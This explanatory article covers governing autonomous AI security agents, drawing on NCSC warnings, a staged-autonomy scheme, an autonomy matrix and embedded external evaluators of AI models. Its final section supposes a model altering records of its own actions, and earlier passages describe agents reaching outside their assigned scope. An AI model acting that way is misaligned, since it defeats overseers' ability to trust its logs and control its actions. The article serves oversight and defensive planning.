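The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is planning Cyber Shield, a national system of defensive agents. The NCSC believes attackers can already use AI to cut the search for weaknesses from weeks to minutes, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Computer Weekly reports that the agents would find weaknesses and defend against them "without necessarily needing human intervention". But Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the project still needs, among other things,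 AI that the NCSC would consider reliable and explainable enough for live systems.

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), posted on 24 November, describes a marked rise in such attacks since September. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers are combining hacking software built for authorised testing with cheap AI models. The resulting agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and learn immediately from failed attempts. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a week later, after two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, the NCSC urged organisations to patch within hours.

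The November post also contains the best reply to the argument from speed. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, that their activity was noisy and easy to detect, and that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. A company that has already removed a forgotten password or patched an exposed server doesn't have to decide in six minutes how to respond to an attack on it. However, the NCSC published no counts, so outsiders can't check the size of the rise or the share of attacks that were preventable. Good practice also doesn't help a SOC once an intruder has found an unpatched server.

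Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. Martin (2026) sets out Chismon's reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's agent often gets no such signal, and it acts on the live systems it is supposed to protect, where a bad firewall rule can stop a business as effectively as an attack. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, and that defensive agents are not yet ready to be relied on.

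His contrast between attack and defence is convincing, but requiring a person to weigh every action goes too far. The NCSC's own framework judges automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A one-hour lock on an ordinary employee's account is at least limited in reach and easy to reverse. Faster attacks make delay more dangerous without making the agent more accurate. They therefore strengthen the case for preapproving small, reversible actions, but the case for preapproving untested or irreversible ones remains much weaker.

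ReliaQuest has a commercial interest in the argument from speed, but some other vendors are more cautious. Sublime Security advises buyers never to give an AI system full autonomy at the outset, whatever its vendor promises. In SecurityWeek, Michael Adjei of the vendor Illumio doubts that most organisations can defend themselves at machine speed while old infrastructure and slow patching hold them back.

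### Granting autonomy in stages

An operator can turn the agencies' advice on phased deployment into five stages and apply them separately to each kind of action. The table shows the stages for locking an account, with illustrative thresholds.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run silently | The agent records the locks it would make, and analysts work without seeing them | Its proposals match independent verdicts on current cases and on old attacks added to the queue; it makes no attempt to leave its scope |
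| 2. Recommend | Analysts see each proposal and carry out any lock themselves | Analysts make no more mistakes than before, even when some of the proposals are deliberately wrong |
| 3. Act on approval | The agent locks the account once an analyst agrees | About 300 varied proposals without an error, confirmed by calling employees; analysts can undo a lock quickly in a drill |
| 4. Act with rollback | The agent locks the account for an hour, and an analyst reviews the case within that time | Several months with no rise in errors, in which analysts reversed every wrong lock before it did lasting harm |
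| 5. Act alone | A person audits a random sample afterwards | The audits continue for as long as the agent does |

The silent stage is worth the wait because the agent's mistakes do no harm during it and cannot influence the analysts. In Microsoft's trial, wrong verdicts did influence analysts. Analysts also make mistakes, so another person should settle any case where they and the agent disagree.

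At stage 3, the operator should count the agent's wrong proposals, including those that analysts refused. A mistaken lock does no damage if an analyst refuses it, but at stage 4 it would take effect.

The operator should also count every result since the last change to the agent, rather than restarting the count after each mistake. If the count restarts, even an agent that is wrong 1 percent of the time will eventually get 300 locks in a row right, after about 1,900 locks on average, and the operator would then promote it because of a lucky run.

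Moving an agent down a stage should take much less evidence than moving it up. The six agencies recommend automatic restrictions when an agent behaves unexpectedly. If the email agent tried even once to reach a system outside the current case, that would justify returning it to stage 3 while somebody investigates. If the attempt turns out to be harmless, the company has lost only a few hours of analysts' time.

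Some actions should never reach the last stage. Disconnecting the payment server is so rare that it will probably stay at stage 3.

### A written record of what the agent may do

It is easy to lose track of permissions granted in stages. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) cites a survey in which 41 percent of organisations used generative AI for security under strict policy, while 39 percent used it informally with no policy. The matrix is a table with one row for each security workflow in which an agent's mistakes could be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row records how independently the agent may take each kind of action, who is accountable, where a person can intervene, what harm remains possible, and what would prompt a review of the decision.

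In a summary for the training organisation SANS, Zeltser distinguishes five kinds of action (read, write, send, spend and delete) and five levels of autonomy:

- manual: a person does all the work
- advisory: the AI recommends and a person acts
- supervised: the AI acts after a person approves
- conditional: the AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions
- independent: the AI acts and a person audits afterwards.

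The last four correspond roughly to stages 2 to 5. Zeltser considers the step from supervised to conditional the biggest, because that is when the agent can first act without approval. In *Trust, Then Autonomy*, bfilar uses "supervised" differently, for a system that acts within limits and that people review later, so a written record should describe the level as well as name it.

The next table shows the matrix filled in for the suspicious-email agent, with invented roles and limits. In this example, the agent has already passed stage 3 for quarantining messages and locking accounts.

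| Workflow | Autonomy | Who answers | Where a person intervenes | Remaining risk and safeguard | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a reported email | Search records: independent. Close the case: supervised | Triage lead | Confirms each closure | Analyst accepts a wrong "harmless" verdict; blind checks on a sample | A blind check finds a missed attack; 90 days pass |
| Remove copies of the email | Quarantine: conditional. Delete: manual | Email administrator | Can release any message | A genuine email arrives late; quarantine keeps it recoverable | More than 1% of removals are wrong; 90 days pass |
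| Lock an account | Conditional, for one hour | SOC manager | Reviews each lock within the hour | Employee loses work; hourly cap on locks | Two wrong locks in a quarter; 90 days pass |
| Isolate a server | Supervised | Head of IT operations | Approves the named server | Wrong server goes offline, or the attack spreads during the wait; tested plan for reconnection | One wrong proposal; 90 days pass |

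The person accountable for a row needs the power to lower the agent's autonomy immediately. A vendor can't be that person, because it does not set the permissions or see every case. Chismon notes that some board members see little difference between an attack and a botched defensive action that takes down the company's IT, except that "the board can’t shout at an attacker over the phone".

The trigger for the account lock follows Zeltser's example of reopening a decision after an agent removes two legitimate messages in a quarter. A fixed count like this works well only at the right volume. At 20 locks a week, an agent that is wrong once in 1,000 locks would set off the trigger in about 3 percent of quarters, and one that is wrong once in 100 would set it off in about 73 percent. At 200 locks a week, the more accurate agent would also reach about 73 percent. A busy SOC should therefore use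 an error rate instead.

After a significant change of model, the operator needs to review every row again because, as Zeltser puts it, the agent earned its autonomy under the previous model. A new or updated tool can matter just as much. If an update lets the lock tool accept administrators' accounts, the possible harm grows even though the model is the same. The operator can run the new version alongside the old one without letting it act, and compare them on the same cases, so a good replacement regains its permissions quickly. This requires the vendor to announce changes and keep the old version available for a while, which a buyer can ask for in the contract.

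Zeltser says that the matrix is a policy and that each row still needs to be enforced through the tools' permission settings or manual checks. The framework draws on earlier professional work, not on an experiment comparing companies with and without it. Its most reliable benefit is probably that an operator can look up in one place what its agents may do.

### Assessors inside the AI companies

An operator cannot inspect how a vendor trained a model or read the transcripts of its internal tests, but a few outsiders now can. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank,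 but those examiners act for a regulator, whereas METR is a nonprofit.

OpenAI described a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay matters to an operator that keeps using the model before the findings are published.

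More assessors should follow under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the audits will cover. The audits' usefulness to operators will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish.

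Even a thorough and favourable assessment of a developer would not certify a security agent that another company builds on the developer's model. An assessor might establish that the model rarely acts outside its assigned scope in the developer's tests. But the company connects the model to its log search, gives it credentials and instructions, and has it read emails written by attackers. The assessor hasn't tested whether the agent can read the company's login records, whether the account-locking tool blocks attempts to lock administrators' accounts, or whether the analysts on duty notice mistakes.

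Bad findings about a model apply to a deployment more readily than good ones. If METR reported that a model had altered records of its own actions, every operator using that model would have reason to check its logs and consider reducing the agent's autonomy. Operators would still need to protect the logs even if METR found no such behaviour. A SOC can therefore add published findings about its agent's model to the events that reopen a row in the matrix.
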